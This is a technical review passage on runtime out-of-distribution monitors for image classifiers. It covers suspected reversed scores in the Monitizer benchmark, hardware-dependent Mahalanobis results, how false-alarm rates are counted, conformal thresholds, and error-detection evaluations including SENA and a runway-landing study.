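Seven monitors have an AUROC below 0.5 on all four borrowed datasets: MaxLogit, entropy, KL Matching, nearest neighbours, Gaussian intervals, SHE and ViM. The entropy and softmax values in each row add up to between 0.98 and 1.04, as expected if the entropy score was used in the wrong direction, since high confidence and low entropy usually go together.

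An independent comparison supports the same reading. Yang and colleagues tested four of the seven in *OpenOOD*, with MNIST as the normal images and LeNet as the network. Their figures for similar images are averages over two sets, one of clothing images and the other of typeface characters from notMNIST.

| Monitor | AUROC on clothing, Monitizer | The same with the score reversed | AUROC on clothing and typeface characters, OpenOOD |
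|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.925 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| KL Matching | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.803 |
| ViM | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.946 |

The two studies use different networks and images, so their figures needn't match. But a different network is unlikely to turn 0.965 into 0.10, and the energy monitor, which doesn't look reversed, has similar values in both studies (0.78 and 0.908).

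Such a mistake would be easy to make because energy and nearest-neighbour distance are high for unusual images, while the largest logit is high for familiar ones. Software that treats all the scores the same way therefore has to reverse the sign of some. *Artifact for Paper* (2024), the software package published with the study, contains the source code and experiment scripts. Rerunning them with each score's direction checked would show whether the mistake was made.

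### Whether any monitor is best

Reversing the seven columns removes much of the disagreement. On KMNIST, seventeen of the nineteen monitors have a corrected AUROC between 0.70 and 0.98. The exceptions are one variant of ASH, at 0.64, and ODIN, at 0.54.

ODIN's AUROC is close to 0.50 on most of the image sets, while plain softmax confidence reaches 0.82 on KMNIST and 0.89 on house numbers. Liang and colleagues switched off ODIN's pixel step for MNIST, so a default setting that keeps it on might explain the poor result. In OpenOOD, where the experimenters chose ODIN's settings on validation images, ODIN's AUROC was 0.924 on clothing and typeface characters.

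The comparison also covers fewer than nineteen separate methods in effect, because six of the monitors gave almost the same results. Temperature scaling has the same rounded AUROC as energy on all twelve kinds of image. DICE, two variants of ASH and, once reversed, MaxLogit are always within 0.01 of energy. This suggests that removing weights, as DICE does, or activations, as ASH does, made little difference on this small network. The match between temperature scaling and energy is more surprising, because energy, unlike temperature scaling, depends on the overall level of the logits.

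The conclusion that no monitor is best on every kind of image still holds, since it doesn't depend on the suspicious columns. Either GradNorm or the Mahalanobis distance has the highest AUROC on each kind, sometimes in a tie. GradNorm leads on both kinds of noise, blur, rotation and adversarial digits. The Mahalanobis distance leads on contrast, brightness, inversion and all four borrowed datasets. Each fails on some images that the other detects. GradNorm has an AUROC of 0.00 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the Mahalanobis distance has one of 0.28 on blurred digits.

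Inverted digits show a real difference between methods. After the correction, the distance to the nearest neighbours and the Gaussian intervals separate them perfectly from normal digits, as the Mahalanobis distance does. Energy has an AUROC of only 0.21, which means it usually scores inverted digits as more familiar than normal ones. This is probably because inverting a digit turns its large black background white, which gives the network much larger inputs. Larger inputs tend to produce larger logits and therefore lower energy. ReAct, which caps the largest activations before computing the energy, has an AUROC of 0.92 on inverted digits, which supports this explanation.

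No monitor scores above 0.57 on changes in brightness, even after reversing the seven suspicious columns. Increased contrast is almost as hard to detect, with a maximum score of 0.64. These distortions may be too mild. If the network still classifies a brightened 3 correctly and its activations hardly change, a monitor has little to detect.

### A result that depends on the processor

The table's Mahalanobis figures are for the standard version of the distance and come from a run on a graphics processor (GPU). When Azeem and colleagues repeated the comparison on an ordinary processor (CPU), both versions of the distance gave very different results, while the other columns stayed the same.

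| Unusual images | AUROC on a GPU | AUROC on a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| KMNIST | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Inverted digits | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The two processors round numbers differently, by up to one millionth. Azeem and colleagues trace the problem to a standard library function that estimates the covariance matrix. The function's output could change by up to 10,000 in total.

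Inverting the covariance matrix is a more likely cause than computing it, though the paper doesn't test this. A covariance is an average of products, so a tiny change in the activations should change it only slightly. But if a neuron is almost always off, its variance is close to zero and its entry in the inverse is very large, so a rounding error in the variance can greatly change the distance.

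The GPU results are closer to what other studies found. In OpenOOD, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.980 on clothing and typeface characters, the highest among the monitors that need no retraining. Monitizer's developers have apparently revised their version since, because the tool's source code now lists a monitor called "mds_new" for AUROC tests and omits the original. A developer who builds such a monitor on one machine and installs it on another should rerun the tests on the second.

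### Four monitors tuned to catch photographs

In the appendix, Azeem and colleagues used random search to tune the parameters of four monitors to catch CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of digits. The table gives the share of digits each tuned monitor accepted and the share of unusual images it caught.

| Monitor | Digits accepted | CIFAR-10 caught | KMNIST caught | Clothing caught | Noisy digits caught | Inverted digits caught |
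|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 90.95% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 9.31% | 0% |
| Energy | 96.73% | 17% | 31% | 51% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Gaussian intervals | 71.13% | 99% | 91% | 91% | 28.63% | 100% |
| ODIN | 83.1% | 2% | 15% | 14% | 19.1% | 0% |

All the figures for borrowed datasets in the paper's full table are whole percentages, which suggests that the test used 100 images from each. With so few images, the margin of error on the energy monitor's 17% is about 7 percentage points either way, but the larger differences in the table are still far too large to be due to chance.

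Azeem and colleagues write that the Gaussian monitor excels on all kinds of unusual input. Its detection rates on photographs, clothing and KMNIST are far above its false alarm rate, but on noisy digits it does slightly worse than chance. It rejects 28.87% of ordinary digits, nearly nine times as many as the energy monitor, and raising alarms at random at that rate would catch slightly more noisy digits than it did. Its lead on noise therefore comes entirely from raising more alarms. The energy monitor did better than chance on noise, catching 7.8% of noisy digits while rejecting 3.27% of clean ones.

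The energy monitor could probably have done better. A stricter threshold can only add detections, so the best setting under this goal accepts just 70% of digits, but the search stopped at one that accepted 96.73%. Azeem and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors ended up at different points of the trade-off between detections and false alarms, and take this as evidence that each monitor needs proper optimization. The test can't rank the four methods because their false alarm rates ranged from 3% to 29%.

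The ranking changed when Azeem and colleagues tuned the same monitors to catch KMNIST instead, using a grid search for energy and ODIN. The Gaussian monitor accepted more digits than the energy monitor and caught more clothing, KMNIST and inverted digits, while the energy monitor did better on noise, blur and rotation. The boxes did better than the other three on noisy and distorted digits, except inverted ones. The paper plots these results as detection rates, so the caution about false alarms applies here too.

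### Why the boxes caught no photographs

The box monitor flagged 9.31% of noisy digits and 9.05% of clean ones, so adding noise barely changed how often it raised an alarm. The noise may have been too mild to matter. The monitor also missed all 100 photographs from outside MNIST, which is stranger. If it had flagged 9.05% of images at random, it would have missed all 100 less than once in 10,000 tries, so the photographs must have triggered it less often than clean digits did.

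Box monitors detected many unknown digits in the experiments by Henzinger and colleagues, and a photograph should be easier to detect than a digit. Several differences between the two studies could explain why their results differ.

One difference is that the original boxes monitored a deeper convolutional network than the MNIST networks in Monitizer's library. But the Gaussian monitor also used the activations of hidden neurons, and it caught 99% of the photographs. If both monitors ran on the same network, its activations contained evidence that the boxes missed.

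The choice of layer could matter more. The original boxes covered four layers, while a random search could easily end up with one poor layer, such as the output layer, which worked so badly for Wu and colleagues on clothing images. Large boxes that begin at zero would also accept any image that activates the neurons only weakly. Henzinger and colleagues used clustering to keep their boxes small.

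Poor tuning still doesn't fully explain the result of zero. The search was for settings that detect photographs, and a setting was acceptable even if it rejected up to 30% of digits, so zero means that no acceptable setting it found detected any photographs. Either the search tried very few settings or something else was wrong.

The alarm may have been reversed here too, so that the software flagged images that fell inside a box rather than outside all of them. If the tuned boxes were also extremely tight, they might contain 9% of clean digits, about the same share of slightly noisy ones, 1% of KMNIST characters and clothing, and no photographs or inverted digits. Those are exactly the alarm rates in the table. This explanation is more speculative than the one for the mirrored columns, since there is no second score to compare with, but it is a good reason not to treat the 0% as a measurement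 of what boxes can do. Azeem and colleagues couldn't check the result on their CIFAR-10 network because the box monitor ran out of memory.

### MNIST in the OpenOOD benchmark

Besides the test with four held-out digits, the first edition of OpenOOD includes a test in which the network learned all ten MNIST digits and the unusual images came from outside MNIST. The table gives the AUROC for some monitors that work with an ordinary trained network.

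| Monitor | Held-out digits | Clothing and typeface characters | Textures and photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.981 | 0.908 | 0.988 |
| MaxLogit | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.991 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.962 | 0.915 | 0.985 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| ReAct | 0.829 | 0.903 | 0.974 |
| DICE | 0.663 | 0.782 | 0.939 |

Energy and MaxLogit are almost level in the first and last columns, as expected from their formulas. The order of the monitors again depends on the test. The Mahalanobis distance was the best on clothing and typeface characters but was well behind energy on held-out digits. Softmax confidence, the oldest and simplest monitor, was within 0.02 of the best on held-out digits. DICE and ReAct, which were designed to improve on such scores, did worse on both digits and clothing.

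Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, which they acknowledge is a weakness, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. They also note that some methods do well on small datasets such as MNIST but poorly on others. In their tests with similar images, the Mahalanobis distance method scored 0.980 on MNIST and 0.665 on CIFAR-10.

The next edition no longer uses MNIST as the normal data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train their classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and two versions of ImageNet with 200 and 1,000 classes. They use MNIST digits only to test the CIFAR networks, as unusual images that are easy to flag. They criticize the first edition for relying mostly on small datasets "like MNIST" and CIFAR, and argue that larger ones matter more. That is probably why they dropped MNIST as the normal data, though they don't say so directly. They also argue against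 splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes, as the held-out-digit test does, because this leaves a smaller and simpler problem that is less like real use.

Research on monitors still uses MNIST. The 2025 comparison of ordinary and Bayesian networks described earlier used small MNIST training sets, partly to study the effects of scarce data.

A larger benchmark by Zhang and colleagues supports Azeem and colleagues' main conclusion with better evidence. They tested about 40 methods, using three training runs for each except on the full ImageNet, and found that no single method was best throughout. For unusual images similar to the normal ones, nearest neighbours did better than one version of ASH on CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.906 against 0.753) but worse on the full ImageNet (0.711 against 0.782).

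Zhang and colleagues use stricter tuning rules than Monitizer. They choose a monitor's settings using unusual images from classes that don't appear in the final test. Monitizer's search uses the same kind of image that the monitor will receive, so its results show what a developer can achieve by correctly guessing the kind of future inputs.

The two projects also differ in how they label distorted images. Azeem and colleagues count a blurred or rotated digit as unusual and expect an alarm. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues count a blurred dog as a normal image, since it is still a dog and the classifier ought to recognize it. An alarm on a blurred but readable 3 would be a detection under Monitizer's rules and a false alarm under the rules of Zhang and colleagues' test.

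## How false alarms are counted and what the figures mean

A published false alarm figure depends on which alarms the experimenter counts as false and which total they are divided by. The pattern, box and Gaussian experiments share a network design, but each uses a different denominator, so their published figures can't be compared directly.

### One set of alarms, three ways of dividing

Cheng and colleagues report the share of all images that trigger an alarm from their on-off patterns, and the share of those alarms that are on misclassified images. Neither figure is a false alarm rate or a detection rate, but readers can calculate both rates from these figures and the network's error rate, which is also reported.

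Henzinger and colleagues report each outcome as a percentage of the whole test set. Their bars show wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, wrong predictions that it accepts, and correct predictions that it rejects. The rest, up to 100%, are correct predictions that it accepts. Misclassified known digits and unknown digits both count as wrong predictions.

Hashemi and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of OOD inputs that the monitor marks as OOD. They define the false alarm rate as the share of normal images "out of all marked inputs", which is the false discovery proportion. But they also call it the type-1 error, which means the share of normal inputs that the monitor rejects.

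An invented test shows how much the choice matters. A network has learned eight digits, and the test set contains all ten.

| Test images | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown digits | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Known digits that the network misreads | 100 | 60 |
| Known digits that the network reads correctly | 7,900 | 340 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 |

| Definition from | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
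|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Alarms among all images | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Errors among alarms | 1,660 / 2,000 | 83% |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Wrong predictions rejected, among all images | 1,660 / 10,000 | 16.6% |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Wrong predictions accepted, among all images | 440 / 10,000 | 4.4% |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Correct predictions rejected, among all images | 340 / 10,000 | 3.4% |
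| Hashemi and colleagues | Unknown digits detected | 1,600 / 2,000 | 80% |
| Hashemi and colleagues | False alarms among marked inputs | 400 / 2,000 | 20% |
| Hashemi and colleagues | False alarms as type-1 error | 400 / 8,000 | 5% |

The same monitor has a false alarm figure of 3.4%, 5% or 20%, depending on how false alarms are counted. If its task is to reject wrong predictions, it raises false alarms on 340 of 7,900 correct predictions, or 4.3%. The 83% should also be compared cautiously with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who tested only ordinary digits. Without the 2,000 unknown digits, the monitor would raise 400 alarms, and only 60 of them, or 15%, would be for errors.

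When bars show shares of the whole test set, their heights depend on the number of known digits as well as on the monitor's behaviour. Suppose a monitor always rejects 10% of the digits that the network reads correctly. With two known digits, images of known digits make up about a fifth of the test set, so the bar for false alarms shows about 2%. With nine known digits, it shows about 9%. Dividing the bar's value by the share of test images that the network classifies correctly gives the false alarm rate.

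For the Gaussian monitor, the two possible meanings of "false alarm rate" can give very different figures. Its best MNIST setting detected 80.0% of unusual images, with a published false alarm rate of 9.8%. If 9.8% is the share of alarms that were false, the share of normal images rejected depends on how many digits the network had learned, which Hashemi and colleagues don't report for this test. That share would be about 1% with nine known digits, 9% with five and 35% with two.

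They may have measured the type-1 error, since they set the threshold at a quantile of the scores of normal data, which fixes that error directly. But their written definition suggests they measured the share of alarms that were false. The choice of measure affects their comparison with the boxes, in which they matched the false alarm figures of the two monitors. If they matched the share of alarms that were false, a monitor that detects a tenth more unknown digits also rejects a tenth more known ones, so part of its advantage comes from raising more alarms.

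The standard benchmark figures have a similar problem, because papers differ on which images count as positives. Many papers count normal images as positives, so their false positive rate is the share of unusual images that pass when 95% of normal ones do. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) counts unusual images as positives, so its false positive rate at 95% is the share of normal images that a monitor rejects when it catches 95% of the unusual ones. The two measures have almost the same name, but a monitor can do well on one and badly on the other.

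### When unusual inputs are rare

The detection rate and the false alarm rate don't depend on how common unusual inputs are, but the share of alarms that are true does. If π is the share of inputs that are unusual, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 images and a monitor with 80% detection and 5% false alarms.

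| Unusual inputs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |
| 1 in 5 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

Tests on MNIST correspond to the upper rows. In the held-out-digit test, 10% to 80% of the images are unknown digits, and tests with clothing often use equal numbers of clothing and digit images. A machine that reads forms may receive something other than a digit once in a thousand images or less often. At one in a thousand, about 98% of this monitor's alarms would be false.

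Such a monitor may still be useful. An alarm raises the chance that the image is unusual from 0.1% to 1.6%, and only about one in 4,700 accepted images is unusual. Its usefulness depends on what has to be done after each alarm. An office may be able to have someone check 5,000 forms in 100,000, but a car can't brake for one frame in twenty. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose system flags transactions as likely fraud. Someone has to review each flagged transaction and perhaps contact the customer, so the bank cares how many of them are genuine.

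If one input in 1,000 is unusual, the monitor in the table would need a false alarm rate of 0.08% instead of 5% for half of its alarms to be true. A rate this low is hard even to measure on MNIST, because it amounts to only eight false alarms on the 10,000 test digits. With so few, the true rate could easily be half the measured rate or nearly twice it.

### Choosing a threshold on separate images

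A developer can control the false alarm rate through the threshold, but needs to set it using normal images that neither the network nor the monitor has learned from. Training images would make the rate look too low, because a box contains every image used to build it, and a nearest-neighbour monitor finds each stored image at distance zero from itself. A threshold that lets 99% of the training images pass may therefore reject far more than 1% of new digits.

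The developer needs three separate groups of images: one for training, one for calibrating the threshold and one for the final test. If the final test images are also used for calibration, the measured false alarm rate describes images that have already influenced the monitor. The same problem arose when Henzinger and colleagues built boxes partly from test digits.

Conformal inference is a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. For a monitor with a target false alarm rate of 1%, it works as follows.

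1. Set aside 999 normal images before training.
2. Compute the monitor's suspicion score for each of them and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the 990th smallest score as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when a new image has a higher score.

When the score of a new normal image from the same source is ranked with the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The image raises an alarm only if its score ranks in the top ten, which has a 1% chance. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and it doesn't matter how they are calculated. If several images can have the same score, as with the whole-number votes of the Gaussian monitor, the false alarm rate may be below 1%.

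With n calibration images and a target α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A target of 1% therefore requires at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the highest score among them.

The same rule can be written as a p-value, which is small when few calibration images look as suspicious as the new one. In the version that Bates and colleagues study, adapted here to scores that are high for unusual images, the p-value of an image x with score s(x) is

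$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration images with a score of at least } s(x)}{n + 1}$$

If four of the 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a monitor with a 1% target raises an alarm. The added 1 counts the new image itself. Without it, an image that scored above all the others would get a p-value of zero, which 999 images are too few to justify. The inequality in the formula printed by Novello and colleagues is reversed, so a developer who copied it unchanged would give the smallest p-values to the least suspicious images.

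### What the conformal rule guarantees

The 1% is an average over all the sets of calibration images that the developer might have drawn. In practice the developer has one set, and its threshold can be somewhat too low or too high. Novello and colleagues give the distribution of the resulting false alarm rate. For n calibration images and a target α it is a Beta distribution:

$$F \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\ n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

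With 999 calibration images and a target false alarm rate of 1%, ℓ is 10. The actual rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 1% for nearly half of them. With 9,999 images, the range shrinks to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose a target false alarm rate of 10% and measured the actual rate on all the other photographs. The spread of the 53 rates around 10% closely matched the formula.

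A developer who wants more than a guarantee about the average false alarm rate can choose a higher threshold. With 999 calibration images, setting the threshold at the 994th smallest score keeps the false alarm rate at or below 1% for about 93% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 0.6%, so the monitor also detects fewer unusual images. Bates and colleagues develop p-values whose guarantee holds for every target rate at once, with a probability that the user chooses. Their experiments show that this stronger guarantee sometimes leads to fewer detections.

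Novello and colleagues want published evaluations to include such a margin because the AUROC and the false alarm rate on a benchmark are estimates from a finite sample and may be too optimistic by chance. Their "conformal" versions of both figures are deliberately pessimistic, so that the true performance is at least as good with high probability. They have certification in mind, where an authority would accept a less precise figure in return for assurance that it doesn't overstate the monitor's performance.

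The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same images is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If a developer calibrates on digits written by census staff and the system then reads digits written by students, the 1% guarantee may no longer hold.

The rule doesn't control the false alarm rate for any particular class. If all the false alarms fell on 8s, a rate of 1% overall would mean rejecting about 10% of the 8s. The rule also doesn't determine the detection rate. A monitor that assigns scores at random would meet the 1% target but catch only 1% of the unusual images.

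Using one calibration set for many new images also causes a problem, because it makes their p-values correlated. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new image looks a little more suspicious, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates with two draws of the calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two normal images is only 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration images, but the effect adds up over many images. An operator might use Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, on a whole batch to check whether the inputs have changed. With a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time.

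Conformal p-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a target α for a batch of m images. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the images with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit still holds on average when all the images share a calibration set.

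Rare inputs are also difficult here. In a batch of 1,000 images with a target of 10%, flagging a single image requires a p-value of at most 0.0001. With 999 calibration images, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure must flag at least ten images or none. Flagging just one would take 9,999 calibration images. The procedure also needs the complete batch, whereas a runtime monitor usually has to flag or pass each image as it arrives.

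### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

These methods control how often a monitor rejects normal images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong thing to count, because a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, and an input's similarity to the training data is only a rough guide to whether the prediction is wrong. They define the model's scope as all inputs that it classifies correctly, and want monitors to reject everything else. This changes how monitors are tested, but the monitoring methods can stay the same.

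They argue in part that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and the accuracy of a ResNet-34 classifier fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step the images have clearly changed, but the network still classifies four in five of them correctly. If a test labels all of these images unusual, a monitor scores better by discarding the correct answers. By contrast, it is easy to check whether a prediction is wrong if the dataset is labelled.

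Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers as normal images, but not MNIST. Each dataset had nine sets of unusual images: three from other datasets, three with distortions and three with adversarial changes. With two networks, this made 54 tests. They compared six monitors in these tests: boxes, the Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence, energy, and the last two each combined with ReAct.

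They also simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to reject every unusual image and accept every normal one. Even in the tests with images from other datasets, where every unusual image is an error, its median detection rate for errors was below 93% because it accepted normal images that the network had misclassified. When the unusual images were distorted or adversarial, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

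The size of this effect depends on the network's accuracy and on the mix of images. The effect would look harmless on MNIST. Cheng and colleagues' network misclassified 119 of 10,000 digits, so if a test added 10,000 pictures of clothing, a perfect OOD detector would catch 10,000 of the 10,119 errors, or 98.8%. But if only one input in 1,000 is unusual, 100,000 inputs contain 100 unusual images and about 1,190 misclassified digits, and the same detector would catch only 8% of the errors.

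The ranking of the monitors changed with the test too. Boxes clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead in detecting unusual images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when errors were the target. Boxes have no threshold, but Guérin and colleagues set the threshold for each of the other five monitors at the value that gave the best F1 score. A developer can't do this without knowing the right answers in advance, so the comparison favours those five.

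In a further test, they built boxes (without clusters) from all the training images and then from only those the network had classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average detection rate for errors from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. Cheng et al. and Henzinger et al. had already left these images out.

### Why tests with unusual inputs remain useful

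A classifier may label an unusual image correctly by luck. Hodge and colleagues explain that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, applies only to specified operating conditions. Outside those conditions, nobody has shown that the system is safe, even if its latest prediction is right. An operator who learns that a scanner has started to produce blurred images can also repair it before errors become frequent.

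A further, practical reason is that an accurate network makes few errors to test a monitor on. If a monitor catches half of 119 misread digits, the margin of error on its detection rate is about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 point if it catches half of 10,000 unusual images.

Guérin and colleagues still recommend including unusual images in tests of error detection, which papers rarely do. Papers should then report the results separately for each group. In the invented test with eight known digits, the monitor catches 1,660 of 2,100 errors, or 79%. This combined figure mostly reflects the unknown digits, of which the monitor catches 80%, and doesn't show that it catches only 60% of the misread known digits.

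### SENA: a threshold that takes errors into account

*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that sets its threshold using the network's mistakes. For each class, the program collects the training images' activations just before the output layer and separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. To represent the class, it keeps correctly classified images from the densest regions, equal in number to 10% of the training set. This saves memory and leaves out unusual examples.

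The program then measures the distances between representatives, and from representatives to misclassified images. The threshold is the mean plus the standard deviation of the distances in the range where the two sets overlap. Suppose the distances between representatives are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the distances to misclassified images are 3, 5, 6 and 9. The overlap runs from 3 to 7, and the distances between those endpoints are 4, 5, 5 and 6. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 0.7, so the threshold is 5.7. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's average distance to the representatives of its predicted class exceeds the threshold.

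Oddly, the design sets the threshold for the digit 3 using real 3s that the network took for something else. In service, the threshold has to catch other images that the network takes for 3s, and these may not lie in the same region as the misclassified 3s.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 38 tests, four of them on MNIST, and counted an alarm as correct only if the network's prediction was wrong. They didn't tune any threshold on test data. Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the alarms match the errors exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

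| Unusual images | Boxes | SENA | Energy | Softmax confidence | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language hands | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten letters | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Clothing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Simpsons characters | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The boxes did best on all four sets, which is another reason to doubt Azeem and colleagues' finding that their boxes caught no photographs. Energy and MaxLogit should rank images almost identically, yet one scored 0.90 and the other 0.60 on the sign-language images. The difference probably comes from their thresholds, which Ferreira and colleagues chose using the training images, where an MNIST network makes very few errors.

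Across the 16 tests with unknown classes, SENA and the boxes had the same average rank. The boxes did better on distorted images and SENA on adversarial ones. Both raised many false alarms on distorted images, because the activations changed even when the network's answer was still right.

The Matthews coefficient, like the share of alarms that are true, depends on the proportion of inputs that should be rejected. For a monitor that flags 80% of the inputs it should reject and 5% of those it should accept, the coefficient is 0.76 when half of the inputs should be rejected and 0.11 when one in 1,000 should.

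### Three kinds of monitor for landing an aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* combines both kinds of test in one system for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The paper sorts monitors by what they examine. One monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted range. An OOD monitor examines only the image, in this case its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. Any monitor that uses the network's activations or outputs counts as an error detector, which would include the boxes, softmax confidence and energy.

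The study divides all its results by the number of images, as Henzinger and colleagues do. Its "safety gain" is the share of all images on which a monitor rejects a wrong prediction, its "availability cost" is the share on which it rejects a correct one, and its "residual hazard" is the share on which it lets a wrong one through. The first test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of them. Readers can use this error rate to convert the published shares into the usual rates.

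| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Errors detected (calculated) | False alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 4.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes (error detection) | 4.0% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors show similar safety gains, but their calculated rejection rates differ. The monitors for operating conditions and image properties rejected wrong predictions only slightly more often than correct ones, so they detected errors little better than random alarms would. The boxes rejected wrong predictions more than twice as often as correct ones. The study treats the way the gains add up as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but the gains of unrelated random alarms would add up in much the same way.

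The results changed when the experimenters added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images. With the mildest noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of the images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting 99.8% of the images, including nearly all the correct predictions. The boxes caught only 12% of the errors and rejected 17% of the correct predictions, which is worse than rejecting images at random. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images and the boxes missed 94% of the errors.

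The study suggests that error detectors are vulnerable in this way because they depend on the network that the noise disturbs. The OOD monitor therefore runs first, and the boxes check only the images that pass. The study argues that the many rejections of corrupted images are acceptable because such images are rare. On ordinary images, however, the three monitors together still missed about half of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct predictions. The study concludes that such losses of availability are too high for safety-critical use.
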